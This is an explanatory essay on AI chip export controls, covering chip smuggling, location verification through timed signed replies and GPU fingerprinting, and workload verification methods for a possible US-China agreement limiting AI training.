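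Renting chips is harder to police than shipping them. Customs officers can't see it, and a customer in Singapore may be acting for one in Shanghai. Cloud engineers would have to measure how much compute each customer uses and link customers with the same owner, while compliance staff find out who that owner is. A Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s at each of 20 unconnected sites and stay under the threshold at every one. That would give it 14,000 chips for running models, though training a single large model across them would be difficult for the same reason as training one across sealed buildings.

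Badly drafted policy can also open gaps by accident. In May 2025 the administration announced that it would not enforce the Biden-era worldwide chip licensing system. This left it unclear whether foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences, and Quartz (2026) reports that some may have acquired Nvidia's Blackwell chips without them. A year later, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) clarified that these subsidiaries still needed licences and had needed them all along.

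The bureau's engineers may not have had much say in the November rule. The bureau said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, which surprised an expert quoted in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Anyone may comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, including engineers outside government who can show how a customer would split its work to stay under the threshold.

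### The case against controls

Critics argue that export controls strengthen the Chinese chipmakers they are supposed to hold back. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei or another domestic maker, which gains revenue and thousands of engineers who find faults in its chips and write software for them. Nvidia's software is a large part of its advantage, and customers who move away from it may not return. On this view, the United States gains a few years but then loses the Chinese market and the leverage that came from supplying it.

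Controls may also make the AI race more dangerous. A government that sees a rival trying to keep it weak has more reason to treat AI as a contest, and less reason to trust an offer of mutual limits. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and China has less to lose from a war there if it can't buy them anyway.

Another worry is that controls concentrate power. They let one government decide who in the world may have large amounts of compute, and they strengthen the few American companies that already have the most. The power to grant exceptions is also valuable, so its use invites suspicion. Warren's letter objects that the bureau gave the Emirati company G42 licence-free access to chips after Emirati investors had put hundreds of millions of dollars into the Trump family's cryptocurrency ventures. This doesn't prove that the investments led to the access.

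The figures on Chinese output weaken the first objection, at least for now. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Even if each had matched an H100, that would be less than half the number Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought in. Kessler had a reason to give a low number, and in September Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chips in 2026. But Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had around 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that China had less than a tenth of them. Huawei would have to sustain its planned 2026 growth for years to close the gap.

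To make the chips, Huawei's suppliers need manufacturing equipment as well as demand, and the United States and its allies restrict that equipment too. The bureau's largest recent settlement, $252 million, was with Applied Materials for shipping such equipment illegally. Engineers who know how chip factories work may therefore contribute more by enforcing the controls on equipment than those on finished chips. China's own limits on the H20 also suggest it would favour domestic chips whatever the United States did.

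Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. The remark is two years old, and a company that wants more chips has some reason to exaggerate. The prices buyers pay for smuggled chips are better evidence that the controls restrict supply. Chinese companies have still released models only months behind the American ones, so the controls seem to have slowed them but not stopped them.

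No comparable data can settle the objection about the race, because it depends on how Chinese leaders would have behaved without controls and on whether American companies use their lead to be cautious or to build the next model sooner. The objection about China's chip industry depends more on timing. If AI becomes dangerous within about five years, a shortage of chips in China during those years matters more than a stronger Huawei afterwards. Someone who expects it to take twenty years has much less reason to take a job enforcing these controls, since by then China may well make all the chips it needs.

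## Checking where AI chips are

Much of the work of enforcing export controls is finding out where chips went, and often even the manufacturer doesn't know. In its 2025 fiscal year, Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for $23.7 billion, 18% of its revenue, but shipments there came to less than 2%, according to company filings cited in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026). Smugglers benefit from that kind of gap, and Epoch AI estimates that they have moved hundreds of thousands of chips into China. Location verification would let a regulator check where a chip is after the sale without sending an inspector.

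### How a quick reply limits the distance

The most promising method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer means the chip is nearby. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in April 2024, explains how regulators could use this method against smuggling.

Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur is allowed to have a batch of chips. A trusted server in the same city sends one of the chips an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with its secret key, as it does in attestation, and returns the signature. The server checks the signature against its record for that chip and notes how long the exchange took.

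Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so a chip that replies within t milliseconds is at most 100t km away. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply after 8 milliseconds, the chip is within 800 km. Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is about 1,900 km away, so the chip isn't on Hainan or the Chinese mainland.

A smuggler might use radio links or hollow fibres, which are faster than ordinary fibre and carry signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. At that speed, a chip that replies in t milliseconds can be at most 150t km away. For a reply in 8 milliseconds the limit is 1,200 km, which is still 700 km short of Hainan. A regulator in Kuala Lumpur could safely accept any reply that arrives within 12 milliseconds.

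The chip is usually much closer than the limit calculated from its response time, because cables take detours, routers delay traffic, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. The server doesn't need to measure these delays, because counting them as travel time can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. But the result is only precise to within about 10 to 1,000 km, according to IAPS, compared with 3 to 100 metres for GPS. That is often enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which data centre it is in.

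The method works badly close to a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within 0.9 milliseconds, including the time for signing, and a chip that is where it should be might fail. The servers also have to be near the customers, so someone who understands how internet traffic flows has to decide where to put them and revise the plan as networks change. Network researchers have experience with this kind of measurement. Weinberg, Cho and colleagues used ping times, the delays of short test messages, to estimate the locations of 2,269 commercial proxy servers, whose operators offer no proof of where the servers are.

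### What a smuggler can fake

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply, but this only makes the chip look farther away. To make it look closer, the smuggler would have to send the signed reply before the random number arrived. Ordinary pings don't have this protection. According to *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019), attackers can shorten some measurements and lengthen others to fake a location to within a few tens of kilometres of their target.

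Comparing how quickly a chip replies to several servers can still give the wrong location if the replies are delayed. IAPS therefore distinguishes between locating any chip anywhere, which needs more research to do securely, and checking that a chip is not in a forbidden country. The second is easier, and IAPS thought it was probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible. A smuggler with a private cable can send replies faster than is usual on the public internet, which would defeat a check based on typical internet speeds but not one based on the speed of light.

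Copying the chip's secret key would defeat this check. Suppose a smuggler sends the chip to China and leaves a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur to answer for it. If the computer forwards each random number to China and waits for the signature, the delay reveals that the chip has moved. But if the smuggler has copied the key onto the computer, it can sign the number itself and reply in time. Confidential computing offers little protection against physical attacks, and *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) warns that someone who has the chip might be able to read the key with an ion beam or a laser microscope.

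Each chip has its own key, so a laboratory attack would be a slow way to hide 10,000 chips. A software flaw that exposed many keys at once would be more serious. Manufacturers can fix such a flaw with new firmware, unless the owner can reinstall the old version. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware is probably not secure enough, and new chips could be needed.

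### Fingerprints instead of keys

Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by its physical quirks, which are harder for a smuggler to copy onto another computer than a digital key. Their program makes an AI chip's many processing units race repeatedly to add one to a shared counter. Tiny manufacturing differences affect the order in which the units reach the counter, so the same chip tends to produce a similar pattern every time.

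The server sends a number, called a seed, that sets which parts of each unit take part in the race and how long they wait. A new seed produces a new pattern, so the smuggler can't replay an old one. Before selling the chip, the manufacturer would record its patterns for a large set of secret seeds.

Tee and Happel tested this on 24 rented Nvidia H200s. They ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs as the record and tried to match the other two to the right chip. They succeeded 98.8% of the time with a single run, and every time when they took the better match of two runs. The 95% confidence interval for the second result has a lower bound of 98.5%.

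These are good results for a first attempt, but a real system would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands of chips, not 24. Nobody knows yet whether the patterns survive transport, ageing and changes in temperature. The program also takes about 2.9 seconds to run, which is a long time compared with the signal's journey. A smuggler who made the chip run 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide 2,900 km of fibre. Nobody has shown that a smuggler couldn't simulate the chip, either. Tee and Happel recommend repeatedly trying to break the method, and say that knowledge of the chips' inner workings, which Nvidia keeps secret, would help a great deal.

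*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a different fingerprint, based on the small rounding errors that a processor makes in long calculations. These errors depend on the type of chip, so they could reveal that someone had replaced an H200 with a cheaper processor, but not with another H200.

### Inspections, GPS and inventories

Other methods give a more exact location but are easier to fake or cost more to repeat.

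| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Which chips are in a building that day | Takes a lot of staff time, and the owner can stage a scene |
| GPS | Position to within about 3 to 100 metres | Equipment costing about $200 can fake the signal, which is also weak indoors |
| Inventory software | Which chips are connected to the owner's systems | The owner may control the records |
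| Return of randomly chosen chips | Whether the buyer can still produce them | Interrupts the buyer's work, and a smuggler may have time to fetch them |
| Timed replies | The greatest possible distance from a server | Depends on the key, and only works once the chip is switched on |

Physical inspections are more useful if the inspectors test the equipment. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, draw this lesson from the alleged dummy servers in the Supermicro case. They want inspectors to confirm that machines work, look for signs of tampering with serial-number stickers, and check the representatives' credentials against those the company sent beforehand. Video inspection is cheaper, but they warn that the owner could use AI to fake the feed.

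Dummy servers can't sign anything, so timed replies would have exposed that kind of deception without a visit. They would also help in simpler cases. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. Light in fibre takes at least 50 milliseconds to travel from Mumbai to Moscow and back, so a server in Mumbai would have detected the delay even if the chips had answered every message.

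Timed replies don't help while chips are in a crate or a warehouse. Tom's Hardware reports that American agents have dealt with this by hiding trackers in selected shipments of AI servers. That works for suspicious shipments, but agents could hardly do it for every shipment.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another method that could be used, in which machines regularly confirm that their neighbours are still there. This intrudes less on the customer because it doesn't reveal where the machines are. A smuggler would have to move the whole group together to avoid detection, as the conspirators in the Supermicro case allegedly did.

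### CSET's assessment

The most thorough public evaluation of these methods is *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They judged each method by whether it is accurate, secure and repeatable, and whether others can verify its results. Only inspections and timed replies passed. They rejected having buyers mail chips in for inspection, but Avellar and Grunewald rate a similar idea, random return requests, as highly effective.

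CSET recommends a central system of timed replies, with physical inspections to follow up leads. At first, companies would choose their own method, so that industry could develop and test several. The Bureau of Industry and Security could later require whichever worked best. A single body would keep track of where every chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, so that it stayed clear whether a distributor or a reseller was responsible for it. An independent organisation certified by the bureau would run the servers.

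CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions to compare the costs of inspections and timed replies. In every scenario, timed replies found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did, Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* This is strong evidence about relative cost if CSET's range of assumptions covers real conditions, but it doesn't establish how many diverted chips either method would find.

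CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial", whereas IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. They may differ mostly because they are considering systems of different scope. A few dozen servers and some software could plausibly cost less than $1 million, but a national system also needs a registry, an operator, customer support and people to follow up alerts. Even $100 million, a hundred times IAPS's figure, would be 4% of the value of the servers in the Supermicro indictment.

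Feldgoise and colleagues say that location verification has significant shortcomings that policymakers have given too little attention. It would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but they think it is impossible to know how much smuggling the extra expense would deter. Someone also has to pursue each lead. A chip that stops responding may be in China, but it may also be broken, unplugged or in a data centre with no internet connection. If the system tracked a million chips and 1% stopped responding each month for innocent reasons, the bureau's 25 officials abroad would face 10,000 false alarms a month. A data analyst could make these manageable by looking for clusters, because 5,000 chips that stop responding at one new company are far more suspicious than 5,000 scattered around the world.

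Location verification also would not show who is using a chip or for what, so checking that takes other methods. For example, a Chinese company can rent chips that are allowed to be in Malaysia, and every location check will correctly place them there.

### From a think-tank paper to a bill

Location verification may be the best-documented case of a few technical specialists influencing AI policy. In 2024, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposed that chip companies try this on chips at high risk of smuggling. An unsigned briefing with the same title drew on interviews with seven professors, including Weinberg and Nicolas Christin, who had both worked on locating proxy servers. The briefing says that none of the seven wrote it and that it may not reflect their views.

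In 2025, Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, said that the technology to track chips was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. In May, Foster and the Republican Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in the House, and Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in the Senate. In June, the Center for a New American Security (2025) recommended that chip designers add location software so that owners could prove their chips were not in China. The White House published its AI action plan in July, and Michael Kratsios, who helped develop it, said it explicitly included better location tracking, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

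By December 2025 Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country its chips were in and had demonstrated it privately, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). The software would be optional for customers and would use the chips' confidential computing features. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, published six months earlier, had estimated that tracking chips by timing their replies would take two to four years.

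The paper came before the bill, and the bill came before the software. This order fits Chaver's account, in which IAPS promoted the idea and Nvidia later built it, but it doesn't show that IAPS caused the bill or the software. Foster had designed chips himself and might have reached the same idea from press reports about smuggling. Nvidia already had the attestation features it needed, and it had commercial reasons to prepare a voluntary system before Congress required one. It is more plausible that the specialists made the proposal concrete enough for a legislator to use. Without their work, Congress might have asked for nothing, or for GPS, which smugglers can easily fake.

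The chip measures in Congress gained momentum after revelations that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, whom US officials have accused of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation, and Huang told Congress that he had not shared sensitive information. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) names the Chip Security Act as one of three export laws in the text. As of 9 December, both chambers still had to vote on the bill.

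The act may not require timed signals. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips within a year of enactment. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and timed signals as the options. If the department accepts a company's own statement, the law will add little to the existing paperwork, which smugglers already falsify.

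In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the March text calls for "periodic" inspections, which may let smugglers prepare, and that its deadlines are too long. Rehman admits having no legal experience, but the point about predictable inspections is sound. After the bill passes, much will depend on the engineers who help the department write the rules, because they will have to decide how quickly and how often chips must reply, and what happens when one doesn't.

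### Objections and replies

The most basic objection is that tracking won't work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". A 2025 article in Tech Policy Press argued that nobody could track chips in real time on a large scale, because they sit inside servers in complicated and often opaque facilities. It added that knowing where a chip is reveals little unless you also know who is using it.

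Foster replied in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement chip tracking. When technical safeguards came up, he said, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put this in writing. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review, which interviewed Foster, asked it to confirm his account. Foster sponsors the bill, so his recollection is not neutral.

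The software Nvidia demonstrated in 2025 is better evidence that the basic function works. It doesn't show whether the function would resist a determined smuggler, and the industry's doubts about that are reasonable. Avellar and Grunewald class timed replies as novel, meaning nobody currently uses them to verify export controls, though they expect regulators could introduce them in about a year.

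Foreign customers may also stop trusting American chips. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia had mature technology to track its chips and disable them remotely, and it mentioned the call in Congress for mandatory tracking. Nvidia replied that its products had no backdoors, which are hidden ways around normal security controls, and that there was no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor. CSIS, a Washington think tank, asks in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* whether the bill's measures would preserve global trust in American technology.

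Supporters reply that the bill would require much less than critics fear. *The Chip Security Act*, a publication by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, quotes a clause under which nothing in the bill may be read as requiring a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A server can estimate roughly where a chip is from how long it takes to reply, without reading the customer's data. The group adds that customers whose data centres have no internet connection could choose inspections instead.

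IAPS's 2024 paper discussed "region locking", which would disable a chip or slow it down if nobody could verify its location. The bill Foster described to Reuters in 2025 would also have directed regulators to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. A foreign buyer could reasonably worry that Congress will return to these ideas once every chip has location-checking software.

Location checks could also help trade. By 2025 the United States restricted AI chip exports in some form to all but 18 countries, and smuggling was part of the reason, according to the policy site rebuilding.tech. If customers in Malaysia or Singapore could prove that their chips had stayed there, the US government would have less reason to restrict everyone in those countries. Many buyers might prefer a daily automatic check to a long wait for a licence.

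A database of where the world's AI chips are would be useful to spies and saboteurs, and faulty code on every chip could give attackers a new way in. Engineers can reduce these dangers by recording only which country each chip is in, giving the software as few permissions as possible and paying outsiders to attack the tracking system. Nvidia could also publish the source code and let customers' engineers check that the software on their chips matches it. A Malaysian data centre operator would have more reason to trust software it can check than a promise in an American law, which Congress can change.

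## Checking what AI chips are used for

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, each would need to know whether the other's chips were answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Checking where the chips are can't show this. Methods for finding out are called workload verification.

### Why a limit needs proof

Suppose both countries promise not to train any model above a certain size. If one cheats, the other falls behind and may not learn why until the cheater releases its new model. If the cheater only uses the model internally, the other country may never find out. Each government therefore has a reason to cheat first. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement in which a coalition led by the two countries would restrict large training runs and dangerous AI research. They made verification a key part of the agreement because the parties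 don't trust each other.

Arms-control treaties have checked compliance by measuring physical objects. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) names START, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet strategic weapons, as perhaps the closest precedent, with detailed technical rules for verification. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that trained experts can independently confirm such measurements, but that no comparable measurement shows in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. Workload verification avoids part of this difficulty by checking the computation instead of the model, since the number of operations used to build a model is a physical quantity, even if experts disagree about how dangerous the model is.

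Chips are in one respect harder to open to inspectors than missiles, because the same cluster may serve a bank, help design a drug and analyse satellite photographs for an army. Inspectors who could read everything on it would learn the customers' secrets, the company's training methods and perhaps the model's weights, and one spy among them could undo years of security work. Inspectors therefore need to confirm a narrow statement, such as "this cluster did only the jobs on this list", while learning as little else as possible.

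### Measuring from outside

The simplest approach is to send inspectors, who can count the chips, trace the cables, install tamper-proof cameras and come back without warning. Between visits, they can read a power meter. A large training run draws high, steady power, so a meter gives a rough upper limit on how much computing the chips could have done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to govern AI through hardware, reports that the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, or 150 kilowatts on average. Like inspections and power readings, infrared images don't expose anyone's data, and they can reveal a building that gives off more heat than its owner can explain.

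A power reading shows only how hard the chips are working, so a climate simulation can look much like a training run. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings raise false alarms. Classifiers that combine power with network traffic and chip activity have recognised training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but only where operators cooperated. If they wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate jobs, inspectors at a site running 1,000 such jobs a month would have about 50 false alarms to investigate. Nobody has systematically tested how many real violations a determined operator could disguise.

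Inspectors could also limit how fast chips exchange data. Chips that train a large model together must exchange data constantly, whereas a small group can run a finished model. One proposal would allow fast links within an approved group of chips but limit links outside it to less than 1 gigabyte per second. Inspectors could check the cables and switches without reading any data. But a limit that prevents large training runs today may not prevent them next year. Startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and in the INTELLECT-1 run, sites synchronised only every 38 minutes. An engineer who made training practical across data centres with only slow links between them would also make this limit much less effective.

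Data centre and electrical engineers are well suited to inspection work because they know what a normal site looks like. They could also measure the missing error rates by running AI training and ordinary scientific jobs on one cluster while colleagues try to disguise one as the other.

### Fingerprinting a cluster's traffic

Measurements from outside can't confirm a list of jobs. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose to check the list against a record of everything that entered and left the cluster. The record consists of hashes, short fingerprints like the one a chip makes of its firmware for attestation. Nobody can work backwards from a hash to the data. The method has five steps:

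1. Inspectors make sure that all data entering or leaving the cluster passes through a gateway device.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet in which a sender could hide a message, such as port numbers, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no message either.
3. The gateway computes hashes of the packets' contents and sends only these to the inspectors. The operator keeps the full data.
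4. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching questions and answers to a separate secure facility.
5. The facility repeats the computation and checks that it produces the same answers and the same hashes. The inspectors learn whether they matched, but don't see the contents.

The inspectors need to check only a small sample of the records. If an operator misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record, however large the cluster. If the listed jobs also account for all the chips' working time, the operator had no capacity left for a secret training run.

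Neither side would trust a gateway that the other had built. Building one together wouldn't solve this problem, because no single technique can give enough assurance that a capable state hasn't tampered with a chip. Cankaya and colleagues therefore avoid using any processor that both sides have to trust, and rely on passive optical splitters, simple components that send part of the light in one fibre down another. A splitter lets the operator read everything sent to the inspectors and confirm that it contains only correct hashes. Both sides contribute to the random numbers used to overwrite packets. Each side's device commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the two numbers together determine the result, so neither side can control it. Both sides can check that the gateway used that result.

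The design also has to protect the operator from a dishonest inspector. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 200,000. If each hash covered a single token, an inspector could compute all 200,000 hashes in advance and use them to look up every token in an answer. Cankaya and colleagues recommend that each hash cover at least ten tokens, or a hundred packets. A cryptographer on such a project would look for mistakes like this that the other side could exploit.

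Nobody has built the gateway, but Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in Python. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,600 times as much. Speed is probably not the hardest problem, since other researchers have cleaned traffic in similar ways at 100 gigabits per second, and the German stock exchange uses comparable devices to record trades. Storage looks affordable because the operator of a 100,000-chip cluster would have to keep at most 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, or less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

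The biggest known leak is through the model's own answers. Because of tiny rounding differences, repeating a computation doesn't always give the same text, so the checking facility has to tolerate small deviations. An operator could hide information in these deviations, at roughly 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to leak a 1-terabyte model in under three days. An operator could also signal by faking hardware failures, but could send only about a kilobit a day that way.

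Programmers who write low-level software for AI chips could stop most of this leak by making computations exactly repeatable. In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek released software that does this for a leading model, reportedly with little loss of speed. It would be useful to know whether other companies can do the same on their own chips.

Even a perfect gateway would leave some ways to cheat. An operator might signal through radio waves, power lines or heat, so the site also needs physical monitoring. A cluster could also do a large secret computation whose result is tiny, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question about a military plan. Cankaya and colleagues concede that trying to block every bit of data is probably futile. Their estimates cover clusters that answer customers' questions, not ones that train models. Others would have to decide whether the listed jobs are allowed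 and handle the repeated computation. Amodo Design's pilot covers the repeated computation, so an obvious next experiment is to connect it to the gateway and pay hackers to attack the combined system.

### Putting a guard beside each chip

A gateway monitors only what enters and leaves a cluster, so it can miss work whose results stay inside. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would put a second processor beside every AI chip, in a tamper-proof enclosure. All instructions and data going to or from the chip would pass through the second processor. It could count the chip's operations, keep hashes of the training data and sign a statement about both without revealing either. Because it accounts for all the chip's work, its records could also prove that the chip did not perform a particular task. If someone broke into the enclosure, the second processor would erase its secret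 keys and might permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

A chip's owner has physical access to it for years and so has plenty of time to attack it. Ansari groups the likely attackers by their resources. Companies trying to avoid rules would mostly look for flaws in the firmware. Better-equipped groups could measure a chip's power use to extract its keys, or disturb its voltage at the right moment so that it skips a check. States can cut into a chip and edit its circuits with an ion beam, but they can't do this to thousands of chips. A state would do better to corrupt the design or the factory, which would put the same hidden flaw in every chip.

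Ansari concludes that the hardware doesn't have to be unbreakable, as long as cheating costs companies and non-state groups more than complying. Attacks by states have to leave traces that inspectors can find later, which nuclear inspectors also rely on. People who test the tamper resistance of bank cards and payment terminals have the right experience to check whether an enclosure meets that standard, and each side would want its own testers to do so.

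A cheaper option is to use features that chips already have. The H100 has counters that track its operations, but they were designed for finding faults, and anyone who controls the firmware can access them. Ansari considers the counters good enough for domestic rules with cooperative companies, but thinks the enclosed guard is better for international rules. Nobody has published a figure for how much the guard slows the chip down, so chip architects would also have to find that out.

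### What is ready now

Ansari rates each method by the most advanced version that anyone has publicly documented.

| Method | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Deployable now |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now for finding large clusters, near-term for recognising AI work |
| Workload classifiers | Deployable now with cooperative operators, near-term against evasion |
| Limits on links between chips | Near-term for outside equipment, speculative for limits built into chips |
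| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research and development |
| Enclosed guard processors | Needs research and development |
| Training runs that start only with several governments' keys | Speculative |

The methods that would matter most to a treaty are the least mature. "Needs research and development" means the idea is plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms built into chips would take leading companies 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. If a company started in January 2027, the mechanisms would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and early 2035. The plan depends on a few manufacturers making nearly all advanced chips, which might no longer be true by then.

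Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, are more optimistic about sites that inspectors already know about. They expect inspectors, cameras, outside measurements and repeated computations to be enough to prevent violations there, because inspectors who still have doubts can have the power cut. That is technically true, but cutting the power would also stop permitted work. They assess only technical feasibility and set aside commercial and political objections, whereas Ansari asks which tools would let permitted work continue without exposing it. Inspectors could use today's methods to enforce an emergency halt, but not yet to supervise an industry that keeps running.

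Experts disagree about inspections too. Ansari cites one group of researchers who see no technological obstacle to regular visits to data centres, and another who judge that the most demanding audits, designed to detect active deception, are not yet feasible. Both can be right, since visiting a building is much easier than detecting deception there, as the alleged dummy servers in the Supermicro case suggest. The designers of FlexHEG are confident that some version of the hardware is feasible, though early ones may have to compromise on security. Other researchers call remote enforcement through chips "highly speculative".

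Ansari's 20 methods don't include a traffic gateway. If Cankaya and colleagues are right that a team could demonstrate one within months using parts already on sale, the gateway would fill much of the gap between inspectors with meters and chips that don't exist yet. Someone who expects dangerous models within five years therefore has more reason to work on network equipment than on new chips.

### Chips that nobody declared

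All these methods apply only to clusters that inspectors know about, and a government might cheat by not declaring some of its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that the proposals focused mostly on controlling known sites. They think detecting hidden sites would be the first task to become impossible as the compute needed for a violation falls.

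Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Running at 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁵ operations in about a month, the amount of training compute above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The strongest models of 2026 take far more compute to train, but each year developers need less to reach a given ability. By Epoch AI's median estimate, the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025 would fill 66 data centres of 10,000 H100s each.

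Sales records and informants can help inspectors find some chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but identified the buildings that held only 15% of them. It searched public sources for large sites, so a government with spies and legal powers would do better. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for existing chips only once, when the agreement began. Chip tracking is therefore more valuable if a treaty might follow, because each year of untracked sales adds to the number of chips that inspectors would later have to find.

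### Who would hold the controls

A system that proves what chips are doing could also give a government a lot of power over their users. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that others could use verification methods for harm, and that research on these methods could show people how to evade them. Ansari worries that corrupt governments could misuse chip registries, and that a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, could gain the ability to switch off everyone else's computers. FlexHEG's designers think fully automatic compliance checks on the chip are unlikely to be feasible, partly because countries would see them as violating their sovereignty.

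The danger depends a lot on the design. One proposal would put thousands of small locks across a chip, each of which disables part of it unless someone regularly renews a licence, so whoever issues the licences can shut the chip down. A traffic gateway has no shutdown switch and reveals only hashes to inspectors, which makes it much easier to justify.

But the gateway requires the operator to keep a complete copy of its customers' conversations for as long as the agreement demands. Police or an intelligence agency could order the operator to hand over the archive, and a thief could steal it. Cryptographers could make this harder by splitting the archive's key so that no one party can open it alone, and negotiators could keep the storage period short. There would still be a large archive of private conversations that companies might otherwise have deleted.

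### Building the tools before a treaty

No treaty limits AI training, and the United States and China have not announced talks on one. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of serious AI incidents. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), Bessent presented this as a channel for communication, not a treaty, and the Americans kept export controls on chips out of the talks. China's commerce ministry described the talks as the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

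Later that month, after Xi Jinping visited Washington, China and the US agreed to set up the channel and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the dialogue would also cover methods for testing models.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how this will work. The agreement would be very hard to check with the methods above, because it concerns how commanders use AI rather than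 how much computing anyone does.

Researchers have gone further than their governments. On 24 November, twelve authors from the United States, China and elsewhere published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which discusses how to turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that each country could check. Shih, Song and colleagues describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust. They say the methods vary in maturity and need more research, testing, and discussion with officials and industry. The paper is not binding, but it gives engineers in both countries a common starting point.

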